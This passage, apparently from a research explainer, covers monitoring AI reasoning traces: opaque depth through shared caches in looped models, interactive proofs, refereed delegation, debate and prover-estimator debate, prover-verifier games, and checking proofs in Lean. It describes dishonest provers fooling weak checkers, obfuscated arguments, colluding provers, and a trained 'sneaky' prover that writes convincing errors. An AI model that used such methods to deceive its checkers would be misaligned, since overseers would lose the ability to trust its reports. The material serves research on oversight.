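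Separate caches take up memory, however, so a designer may let several loops share one. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has room for only five caches. Loop 6 then overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on. At the next token, loop 1 reads what loop 6 stored, so it starts from work already five loops deep. Each further token can add another five loops. After 1,000 tokens, the opaque path may be about 5,000 loops long, even though the model runs only ten loops per token.

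If a model has a route from later layers to earlier ones besides the trace, Korbak and colleagues' argument fails, and the text in the trace could be anything, including dots. The paper by Geiping and colleagues that introduced the 32-loop model also proposes a shared cache, so the danger isn't purely hypothetical. Sheffield and colleagues agree that depth in this variant grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

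There is no public evidence that Astra shares caches in this way. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes one researcher who says that models with a fixed number of loops keep separate caches, and that sharing becomes necessary when the number of loops varies but tends to be unreliable. Pachocki's statement would also be false for a model with a shared cache if he meant the depth of a whole answer, though it could still be true if he meant the depth per token. It is unclear from the public part of his statement which he meant.

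Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes a way to settle such questions without companies publishing their designs. Companies would report the opaque serial depth of all their models near the frontier, including internal prototypes, and an outside organisation would verify the figures. Interviewing employees might be enough to verify them, as long as employees also had a way to report false statements. Companies could supplement or replace these figures with tests of what their models can do without written reasoning.

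### What can models do without writing?

Researchers often express the results of such tests as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that a model solves half the time when it has to answer without a trace. Gould and colleagues estimated this horizon for many models in *Think Fast* (June 2026). Using data up to April 2026, they gave a median forecast that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

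Astra seems to have reached that level within months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up by the same team, estimates its horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is rough because many of the tasks are now too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute's figures for mathematics fall in the same range, at about 30 minutes in an earlier estimate and about 40 in the December account.

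Astra's gains were especially clear on tasks that need several dependent steps, such as puzzles and chains of lookups, which is the pattern extra depth would produce. In *Think Fast*, open models needed only about 1.3 times as many layers to double their horizon, so doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times as long. The institute's figures for Astra and for earlier models differ by a similar factor. But the experiments on open models had several confounders, and loops may not help as much as separate layers.

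Looping could also help more than the added depth suggests. Partway through a pass, a model may identify which fact it needs only after the layers that store the fact have already run. A second loop runs those layers again, giving the model another chance to retrieve the fact.

Better pretraining, rather than a change in design, could have raised Astra's horizon. OpenAI's November study (Wang and colleagues) linked this ability to better pretraining. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, but they consider greater depth a plausible contributor.

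A time horizon doesn't count serial steps, because a calculation that takes a person half an hour may consist of many short pieces that a network can do at the same time, and some answers may come from memory. But for a checker following the trace, the horizon is in some ways more informative than depth, because it indicates how much the reasoner can leave out between two tokens. If the reasoner can leave out half an hour of human work and the checker can do only a few minutes' worth in one pass, the checker has to write out the missing steps itself or ask for a more detailed trace.

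## Can the strong model present its work so that a weak checker can follow it?

A checker can verify more claims if it can query the strong model than if it only reads a written proof. If it chooses its queries at random, or judges a debate between the strong model and a second model, it can confirm claims that have no known short written proof, such as which player can win from a given position in Hex on a very large board.

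### What random questions add

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a checker that runs in polynomial time and can use randomness. The checker must accept true claims when the prover follows the protocol (completeness) and, with high probability, reject false claims whatever the prover writes (soundness). Around 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that such checkers can verify exactly the problems in PSPACE, a result written as IP = PSPACE.

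The verifier's coin flips are essential, as Kalai (2018) explains in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*. Without them, a prover can predict every question and write out the conversation in advance. The conversation is then an ordinary written proof, so IP shrinks to NP.

The main tool is the sum-check protocol. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the formula "x and (y or z)" is true for four of the eight ways to set x, y and z. The real number is three. The checker first turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false:

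f(x, y, z) = x · (y + z − yz).

The prover then sends a polynomial in x alone, which should equal the sum of f over all settings of y and z. The checker tests whether the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. It then picks a random number for x, and the prover must justify the polynomial's value at that number in the same way, first with y and then with z.

| Round | True polynomial | Prover's false polynomial | Random number | Value the prover must now justify | True value |
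|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x | 4x | 7 | 28 | 21 |
| 2 | 7y + 7 | 14y + 7 | 5 | 77 | 42 |
| 3 | 35 − 28z | 35 + 7z | 2 | 49 | −21 |

Each false polynomial passes its test. For example, 14y + 7 gives 7 and 21, which add up to 28. But at the end the checker computes f(7, 5, 2) itself, gets −21 instead of 49, and rejects.

The prover escapes detection only if a random number falls where its false line crosses the true one, and two different lines cross at most once. In practice, all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. With a prime near a billion, the prover's chance of escaping detection over three rounds is at most about three in a billion. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ settings, but checking it takes only 100 rounds. Shamir's protocol extends the method to statements that alternate between "there is a move" and "for every reply", which covers games like Hex.

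The prover must send each polynomial before it learns the next random number. If it knew the first number would be 7, it could pick a false line that passes through the true value at 7. So a trace doesn't prove the result if the reasoner wrote both the polynomials and the "random" numbers.

### Checkers of constant depth

The sum-check verifier only sends random numbers during the conversation, so it can leave all its tests until the end and run them in parallel. Each test except the last compares just two neighbouring messages. Majority gates can do the arithmetic in constant depth. A single pass over the finished conversation can therefore confirm who wins from a given Hex position on a board of any size, although no single pass can work out the winner for every position without the conversation.

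*Verifying and decoding in constant depth* (Goldwasser, Gutfreund and colleagues, 2007) shows that an even weaker checker can verify everything in PSPACE. The checker is an NC0 circuit, which has constant depth and gates with at most two inputs, so each output bit depends on a fixed number of bits. The prover does part of the checker's calculation and the checker tests that work, which adds only a constant number of rounds. Because the verdict depends on so few bits, a false claim always has some fixed chance of passing, but combining many repetitions with one wide AND gate makes that chance tiny.

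In these results, the checker has very little to compute, but the prover has an enormous amount. In the 100-variable example, an honest prover may have to add up 2⁹⁹ values to write its first polynomial.

### Provers that can finish the job

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, gives a protocol in which the honest prover's work is polynomial. It applies to circuits of size S and depth d that a simple procedure can generate. The prover states the circuit's output. Then, for each layer of gates, sum-check reduces a claim about that layer to a claim about the layer below. This works because each gate's value is a simple function of two values beneath it. The final claim is about the input alone, and the checker tests it directly.

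For an input of length n, the checker needs time n · poly(d, log S), where poly means some fixed polynomial, and memory proportional to log S. A false claim passes with probability at most 1/2, so 20 repetitions reduce this to about one in a million. The guarantee holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

The checker saves a lot of work when the circuit is shallow, as it is for deciding whether a map contains a route between two places. But if each of a million steps depends on the one before, the circuit's depth is about a million, and the checker's work grows with depth. The checker therefore saves the least work on long serial computations, which are the ones a reasoner most needs a trace for.

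### Two models and a million steps

A second prover solves this problem, and the checker doesn't even need coins. The method comes from Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). Suppose that two models have tracked five cups through a million shuffles and disagree about the final arrangement. The checker proceeds as follows:

1. It notes that the models agree about the start and disagree about the end.
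2. It asks both for the arrangement halfway through the disputed stretch.
3. If their answers match, it keeps the second half of the stretch. If they differ, it keeps the first half.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until one shuffle remains, and carries out that shuffle itself.

In the table, one of the models made its only mistake at shuffle 300,000.

| Round | Arrangement after shuffle | Answers | Disputed shuffles |
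|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Differ | 1 to 500,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 | Match | 250,001 to 500,000 |
| 3 | 375,000 | Differ | 250,001 to 375,000 |
| 4 | 312,500 | Differ | 250,001 to 312,500 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 18 | 299,998 | Match | 299,999 to 300,002 |
| 19 | 300,000 | Differ | 299,999 to 300,000 |
| 20 | 299,999 | Match | 300,000 |

Twenty rounds are enough because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Both models now accept the same arrangement after shuffle 299,999, so the checker looks up shuffle 300,000 in the input, applies it, and sees which model gave the wrong result.

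If one model is right throughout, the checker always accepts its answer, without having to know beforehand which model to trust. The arrangement at the start of the disputed stretch is always true, because the honest model agreed to it, and the other model's arrangement at the end is always false. So when only one step remains, checking it exposes the dishonest model.

In each round, the checker only has to compare two short texts, but the rounds have to happen in order because each question depends on the previous answers. The checker could instead read both complete traces and find the first difference in a single pass, but it would then have to read two million arrangements instead of about 40.

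Most computations have a larger state than five cups. For a program with a billion memory cells, the models send a hash of the memory, perhaps 256 bits long. They compute it as a tree, hashing each cell, then each pair of hashes, and so on up to a single hash at the top. To show the checker one cell, a model sends the cell's content and the roughly 30 neighbouring hashes along the path to the top. The checker can then run the disputed step without seeing the rest of the memory. This is safe as long as nobody can find two different memories with the same hash.

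*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to neural networks. Its referee first finds the training step where two providers diverge, then the single operation within it, such as one matrix multiplication. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Honest providers must get identical results down to the last bit, but different chips add numbers in different orders and so round differently. *Verde* therefore fixes the order, which slowed a Llama model with about a billion parameters by around 60%. Even with two providers, the total computation stays below ten times that of a normal run. Cryptographic proofs need no second provider, but they take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the run.

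A weak checker therefore doesn't have to replay a large reasoner's forward pass, which would take it thousands of years or more. If two parties with the weights disagree about a pass of two trillion operations, they can halve the disputed part 41 times, leaving the checker a single operation to check. This procedure settles what the weights compute, but not whether the reasoning is valid.

The protocols so far make different demands. Here T is the number of steps in the disputed computation.

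| Protocol | Coins | Rounds | Honest prover's work | Soundness requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof for PSPACE | Yes | Polynomial in n | Exponential, as far as anyone knows | Nothing of the prover |
| The same with an NC0 checker | Yes | A constant number more | At least as much | Nothing of the prover |
| Delegation of a circuit | Yes | About d · log S | Polynomial in S | Nothing of the prover |
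| Halving | No | About log₂ T | Running the computation and keeping or recomputing its states | One honest prover and a secure hash |

### When both provers are wrong

In the halving protocol, if two models give different wrong answers, the referee exposes one and accepts the other. If they give the same wrong answer, they never trigger a dispute, which matters when both are copies of one model or have learned the same mistakes from similar data. Protocols that question several provers separately also depend on the provers being independent. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) points out that a verifier cannot check this, so using such a protocol always takes some trust.

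Another approach uses economic incentives. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) describes payments under which two self-interested provers both give honest results. The verifier must be able to check those results, using time and memory that grow logarithmically with the size of the computation, but it never has to do so. This assumes that each prover maximises its own payoff, which two cooperating models might not do.

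A referee can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, consider a researcher who must choose between two models that predict how proteins interact, when testing each prediction requires expensive laboratory work. Two competing provers report the test results, and if they disagree, the researcher tests one disputed value. For simple right-or-wrong predictions, a single test is enough to pick, with high probability, a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better model's. With one prover, comparable accuracy would require testing almost every possible input. Again, though, the provers' effort can be exponential in general.

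### Debate

Many questions have no program that two parties can run. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate for these questions in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers, break the disagreement into smaller and smaller claims, and leave a human or a weak model to judge the last one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One model submits a large change to a program, and the other objects that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function, the second disputes what a library call does, the first cites the documentation, and the second replies that the documentation is for another version. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

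In theory, a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE by judging a debate. If two debaters disagree about who wins from a given Hex position, they can play on from there, and the judge only has to look at the final board. However, the result shows who was right only if both debaters play perfectly, which nobody can do on a large board.

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2023, an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even if its opponent has far more computing power. The judge checks only a small part of the argument, but the debaters have to write out all of it in steps that a human could judge. In the code example, this means documenting how and why every piece of the program works.

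### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Ordinary debate fails when a dishonest debater splits an easy question into hard ones. Beth Barnes described this problem, called obfuscated arguments, in 2020 after it had come up in experiments.

Suppose N is the product of two secret primes of 300 digits each, and debater A claims that N is prime. Both debaters can quickly show that this is false with a standard test, Miller–Rabin, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. A then divides the numbers from 2 to √N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Debater B knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which without factoring N. If B guesses, A divides the chosen range into ten again. It takes about 300 rounds to get down to a single number, and B's chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

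No claim looks worse than the others, so the judge sees B attack one true statement after another. The halving protocol avoids this because the honest model has carried out the computation and knows the true state at every midpoint, whereas here nobody has tried the 10³⁰⁰ possible factors. A judge could run Miller–Rabin too, but few real disputes have such a test.

### Estimating instead of refuting

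Prover-estimator debate no longer asks the opponent to find the flaw. In each round:

1. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely the various combinations of true and false subclaims are.
3. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if the prover named the direction of that error correctly, and loses if it named the wrong direction. In earlier rounds, the prover can gain in the same way when the estimator's probability for a claim is inconsistent with its probabilities for the subclaims.

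In the example with the primes, the estimator can assign each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of being the only one that contains a factor, which is consistent with its estimate that N is not prime. Each range then has a 90% chance of containing no factor, so if the prover picks a range that contains none, the estimate is off by only 0.1. When the prover splits that range again, the next estimate is off by about 0.01. A prover that also can't locate the flaw therefore has little to gain.

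The main theorem covers a debate of d levels and a stability parameter ρ:

- An honest prover that knows the answers to all its subclaims, and whose argument is stable, can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator.
- For every prover, there is an estimator that limits its average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is as small as one likes.

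The estimator needs a circuit of size proportional to q · 2³ᑫ · n · d²/η² that can query the prover's own strategy at every gate. q must be small because 2³ᑫ is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. The proof builds the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody can run that procedure in practice. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one.

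An argument is ρ-stable if small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. Whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε.

Suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective. A quarter of those would have to be wrong to put the majority in doubt, so the claim that most studies support the drug has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. A proof that needs all of its q steps has ρ = q, because an error in one randomly chosen step ruins the conclusion, even though each step has only a 1/q chance of being the wrong one. No value of ρ can be worse than q, because the conclusion can change only if some subclaim is wrong, and the probability of that is at most q · ε.

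Stability also determines how much training the protocol needs. If an opponent in an ordinary debate can only pick at random among ten subclaims, it takes about 10⁵ five-level debates before one exposes the flaw. With ρ = 4, a useful training signal requires on the order of 4⁵, or 1,024, debates. This advantage disappears for proofs with ρ = q.

Only the guarantee for honest provers depends on stability. The protocol may reject a correct but unstable argument, but instability doesn't help a dishonest prover. Both guarantees concern average payoffs, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong, and three of the authors found and repaired the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in a machine-checkable language and reserve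 this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### Training a model to be checkable

All of these protocols need a reasoner that presents its work in a form the weak checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, directly trained models to do this. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct, while a "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect ones that fooled it. Over several rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

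Human readers with little time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, which suggests that a small model can stand in for a person during training. But they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The same game trains one model to explain its solutions and another to write convincing errors, so a developer has to know which of the two the training has produced.

Models trained in this way also solve fewer problems than models trained only to be correct, a drop known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* tries to avoid this drop by using two models. A solver finds the answer, and a translator rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check. The rewritten solution is an argument for the answer, but not necessarily the one that led the solver to it.

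OpenAI worked in a similar order when it announced solutions to ten open mathematics problems in August 2026. According to the company's statement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of Astra first found the arguments. People then used the model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model later translated each argument into Lean, a programming language for proofs. A Lean proof doesn't have to persuade a trained verifier, so a plausible style doesn't help it pass.

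### Proofs that a simple program can check

In Lean, a theorem's statement and its proof are both code. A program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every part follows by a fixed set of logical rules, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it or how long the search took. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, emphasises that the kernel is small and that other programs can check exported proofs independently. Independent checks are useful because the kernel itself can have bugs. In August 2026, its developers published an account of one that had made it unsound.

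The kernel is a weak checker in the sense that it has no mathematical insight, but it may still need a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, producing 13 million lines of Lean with about 30,000 intermediate theorems. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a human effort to formalise the theorem, describes trying to check the result. His own computer ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean checks are also not always shallow, because the kernel sometimes has to do a long calculation to confirm that two expressions are equal.

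About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had none. But the Lean code doesn't always check a paper's main result. Xena reports that of 290 theorems with code, about 38 have code that doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The headline theorem of the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, so Lean has not checked the main result, and OpenAI did not claim that it had.

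The December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture has a similar division. Lean accepted the proof that one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the six manuscripts also assert that there are infinitely many. Lean's check may not cover that claim.

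### Does the statement say what the author meant?

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false.

That mistake is harmless in one respect, because no proof of a false statement will pass. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a theorem assumes a condition that no object can satisfy, any conclusion follows from it, and the kernel will correctly accept a worthless proof.

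A short statement can also depend on a lot of other code. A proposed formal version of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib, the library that human experts have checked. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Understanding the statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition on the list were wrong, the classification would probably be false, and no proof would exist.

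This argument works for theorems that a small error would make false. It works less well for a new result with new definitions, because a model under pressure to produce a proof might choose definitions that make the proof easy. A weak checker can leave the proof to the kernel, but it still has to read the definitions and compare them with the intended meaning.

The same difficulty arises when models prove things about software. De Moura describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. The value of such a proof depends on the definition of "correct". If it means only that decompressing a compressed file restores the original, a program that returns every file unchanged also counts as correct.

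## Will training produce the checkers that theory allows?

People wrote the rules that Lean's kernel follows. A model that checks reasoning in ordinary language has to learn its rules from examples, and it may fail to learn even rules that it could express.

### A solution that training missed

The difference can be large. He and colleagues tested a group that is solvable but not commutative. Each element combines a shuffle of four cups that takes an even number of swaps with a turn of a five-position dial. The ceiling for this group is 1, but models without a trace got only a quarter of the answers right.

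A single pass could multiply a list of such elements in two rounds of counting. Every shuffle of this kind combines zero, one or two steps of a fixed three-cup cycle with a double swap or no swap. In the first round, the model adds up the dial turns and, for each position in the list, counts the cycle steps before it. These step counts determine what each double swap becomes when all the cycle steps are moved to the end of the list. In the second round, the model finds whether the number of resulting double swaps of each kind is odd or even, which is all it needs to combine them.

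The sums alone narrow the answer to four candidates. When He and colleagues retrained six models on lists of 64 and 128 elements, the models identified the right set of four at least 99.9% of the time but picked the right element about 25% of the time, no better than guessing among the four.

The researchers gave these models an unusually rich training signal, the correct running product at every position. Models trained only on the final answer did no better than guessing on any group. They failed even at adding eight numbers modulo 60, which the models with richer feedback could do. A checker trained only on verdicts about whole traces may have the same problem, and labels for each step would give it more to learn from.

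### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Theories of what a single pass can do often disagree. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, applied seven of them to 19 tasks, proved predictions that were missing from the literature, and compared them with the results of three experiments:

- **Learning from examples.** Four-layer models trained on 256 to 65,536 examples of inputs up to length 256.
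- **Longer inputs.** Models trained on lengths 8 to 32 and then faced lengths up to 256. The researchers tried 27 combinations of model size and position encoding.
- **Pretrained models.** Five large language models answered without written reasoning, on inputs up to length 128.

A task counted as easy if at least one model scored 90% or more at the largest size, on a scale where guessing scores 0. The table shows how many predictions were correct. Some tasks did not fit every experiment, and the sensitivity theory covers only some tasks.

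| Theory | A task is easy if | Learning from examples | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | a formula about the order of symbols defines it | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | a constant-depth circuit without majority gates solves it | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | a constant-depth circuit with majority gates solves it | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
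| C-RASP | a program that counts and compares solves it | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Massively parallel computation | a fixed number of rounds of limited messages between positions is enough | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Bounded attention prefix oracles | little information has to pass from earlier text to later text | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | changing one bit seldom changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

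C-RASP's predictions matched the most results in all three experiments. TC0 predicted the results poorly because it rules out only the two tasks that require finding a route, and the models failed at many others. Predictions that a task is hard were generally much more accurate than predictions that it is easy.

For the pretrained models, however, C-RASP's score is less impressive than it looks. These models passed only two of the 17 tasks, so a rule that called every task hard would have been right on 15. The same rule would have scored 11 of 19 and 10 of 16 in the other two experiments, where C-RASP clearly did better.

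A theory can also predict a failure correctly for the wrong reason. Under several theories, PARITY is too hard for a transformer to express. But small models failed to learn it even for strings of eight bits, of which there are only 256. With 65,536 training examples, they got only 50% to 59% right on the training data. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is optimisation, the process that adjusts the weights.

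Some of the tasks resemble parts of a local check. A checker has to determine whether every step test passed. The small models learned this easily and could do it on longer inputs, and the pretrained models managed it too. A checker also has to use position to look up an earlier step that the trace cites, and the small models learned lookup by position at every length.

Using fetched bits was harder for the models than fetching them. When they had to fetch two or three bits and determine whether all of them were 1, they succeeded only up to lengths between 16 and 64. They never learned to fetch the same number of bits and compute their parity, although a table with eight entries would be enough for the parity step. They learned to check whether a given edge is in a graph, which is the test for one step of a route, only after the researchers gave them feedback on every edge. The pretrained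 models could check edges without extra training.

### Programs that count

C-RASP is a small programming language for describing what transformers do. At each position i, a program can test which symbol is there and count the earlier positions that meet some condition B:

C(i) = number of positions j ≤ i at which B(j) is true.

It can also compare counts and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". For example, this program recognises balanced brackets:

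1. At each position, count the opening brackets so far and the closing brackets so far.
2. Mark the position as bad if there are more closing brackets than opening ones.
3. At the end, accept if the two counts are equal and the number of bad positions is zero.

An attention head can do the counting by giving all earlier positions equal weight, which yields the share of positions that meet the condition.

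The same program works for ten brackets and for ten thousand, and none of its lines depends on a particular position. Theorists therefore expect a model that learns such a program on short inputs to succeed on longer ones. They have proved this for an idealised learner that picks the simplest transformer that fits all inputs up to some length. If a C-RASP program solves the task and the training inputs are long enough, this learner finds a solution that also works on longer inputs.

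Training adjusts a model's weights step by step and may not find the ones that would make it the checker theory allows. In Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, only one of the 135 runs on balanced brackets with unlimited nesting still worked at length 256.

C-RASP also lacks an efficient way to look up an item by its content, which real attention does well. To look up keys of m bits, a C-RASP program needs size at least about 2ᵐ/m, while a single softmax head needs only width proportional to m. No C-RASP program can find the previous occurrence of the current symbol and report what followed it, yet small models learned this task and extended it to longer inputs with 5 of the 27 combinations. The lack of a C-RASP program for a task therefore suggests that training may fail, but doesn't prove that it will.

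### Traces longer than those in training

C-RASP gives some reason for optimism about one-pass checkers for tracking shuffled cups. Suppose the trace places each shuffle between the arrangements before and after it. A program can then compare these three items at every step, count the failures and accept if there are none. The program must look back a fixed number of places, which a common extension of C-RASP allows. A checker trained on short traces in this layout should therefore work on longer ones.

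The prediction changes if the problem lists all the shuffles first and the reasoner copies them into its trace. The checker must then also confirm that the copy is accurate. A C-RASP program can't do this for long lists, because its fixed number of counts carries only about log n bits from the list to the copy. An overseer can avoid the comparison by having ordinary software insert the original shuffles into the trace.

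A checker that writes its own reasoning faces another limit. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a C-RASP program with a fixed vocabulary can write the trace for a task, the task is in TC0. Traces in general let a transformer solve every problem in P, but the traces predicted by this theory to extend to longer problems don't let it solve any outside TC0. For any task outside TC0, the idealised learner fails at infinitely many training lengths if the test inputs are long enough. The theorem doesn't specify how much longer than the training inputs they must be, so a checker might still handle traces twice as long as those it trained on.

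Two operations cause the trouble: copying long strings that contain repetitions, and finding the latest of several entries about the same thing. A model that simulates a Turing machine needs the second operation whenever it looks up the last visit to a cell. Kraus and colleagues replace both operations by giving every cell a unique label, called a signpost, and having the model record each change with the old and new values.

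The model can then find a cell's current value just by counting. If a cell starts at 0 and its logged changes are 0 → 1, 1 → 0, 0 → 1, it has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it is now 1. With unlimited signposts, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length, with traces proportional to the machine's running time. A real model needs only about half as many signposts as its context has tokens, or 128,000 for a context of 256,000 tokens.

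They tested these formats on six-layer models trained on lengths up to 30. On PARITY, a change log let the models handle inputs twice as long as those in training, while an ordinary trace failed. On shuffles of five objects, signposts extended the range to 1.7 times the training length, and adding the change log improved results further.

Another of their experiments is closer to what a one-pass checker does. Three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters read code that repeatedly assigned values to variables, then had to state some of the final values without any reasoning. All three did much better when comments gave the old and new values at each change. So a reasoner may be able to make its trace easier to check by writing down what changed.

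Only a few results cover gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer trained with gradient descent can learn to track shuffled objects by writing out each state. This doesn't contradict the barrier for fixed vocabularies, because the paper's setup gives the steps their own names and needs more names for longer problems.

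How far the skill extends depends on the task. If exactly one action leads from any state to any other, as with turning a dial, the model can handle problems much longer than those it trained on. If many actions do, it can handle only a constant multiple of the training length. For example, when a model follows one of five cups, 24 of the 120 possible shuffles move the cup from place 1 to place 2, and the model's attention spreads to irrelevant parts of the text. For these tasks, Huang and colleagues have the model write traces twice as long and train on them. They prove that each round doubles the length it can handle, up to the maximum in their setup. A checker might extend its range the same way, but it would be training on its own mistakes if its verdicts on the longer traces were wrong.

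### How many examples does a checker need?

Balcan and colleagues approach the question from learning theory, which ignores the network's design. They assume a set H of candidate checkers, one of which is always right. The learner receives traces from a fixed source, each with a label that gives the first false step or says that there is none. It should find a checker that errs on at most a share ε of new traces from the same source, and it may fail to do so with probability at most δ. The number of examples it needs is at most

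(1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

The method is to choose any candidate that makes no mistakes on the examples. A candidate that errs on more than a share ε of traces has probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−εm) of making no mistakes on m examples. The probability that at least one such candidate makes no mistakes is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εm), and the formula comes from setting this bound equal to δ.

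With a million candidates and ε and δ both at 1%, the learner needs 100 · (13.8 + 4.6), or about 1,842 traces. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 69 traces. A similar bound covers infinite sets of candidates and grows only with the logarithm of the trace's length.

These formulas show how the amount of data needed grows, but they don't predict that amount for large networks. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, so the formula would require nearly eight trillion labelled traces.

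### The price of perfect soundness

A checker can meet this goal and still accept false traces of a kind that is rare in the source. Balcan and colleagues therefore also define a stricter goal, which requires the checker to reject every false trace for all but a share ε of problems. The learner sees one random correct trace for each example problem. If the checker must also accept at least half of the correct traces, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to |H| instead of its logarithm.

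For example, suppose all possible traces for a single problem are divided into a million groups of equal size, and only the traces in one secret group are incorrect. Each of the million candidate checkers rejects a different group and accepts the rest. A correct trace shows only that its own group is safe, so after 250,000 correct examples, at least 750,000 groups could still be the secret one. To accept half of the correct traces, the checker has to accept about 250,000 of these uncertain groups, and there is at least a one-in-three chance that the secret group is among them.

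Under the looser goal, 1,842 labelled traces are enough for the same candidates. If more than 1% of the traces from the source are false, the examples almost certainly include a false trace, which reveals the secret group. If 1% or fewer are false, a checker that accepts everything is good enough.

A simple rule guarantees soundness for any finite set of candidate checkers: a trace is accepted only if every candidate that fits the examples accepts it. The true checker is one of these candidates, so the rule never accepts a false trace. But to accept 99% of correct traces on 99% of problems, with 99% confidence, the proven bound for a million candidates is about seven billion examples.

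Learners need much less data in some cases. If each problem has only a few correct traces and the learner sees all of them, it can treat every departure from them as an error. The logarithmic formula then applies again, counting problems instead of traces, but the checker will reject valid proofs that differ from the ones it has learned to accept. Structure in the set of candidates can also reduce the data needed. Suppose each candidate allows a different subset of n axioms. A learner can allow only the axioms it has seen in correct traces, and the number of examples it needs grows with n, even though there are 2ⁿ candidates.

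### Allowing a few mistakes

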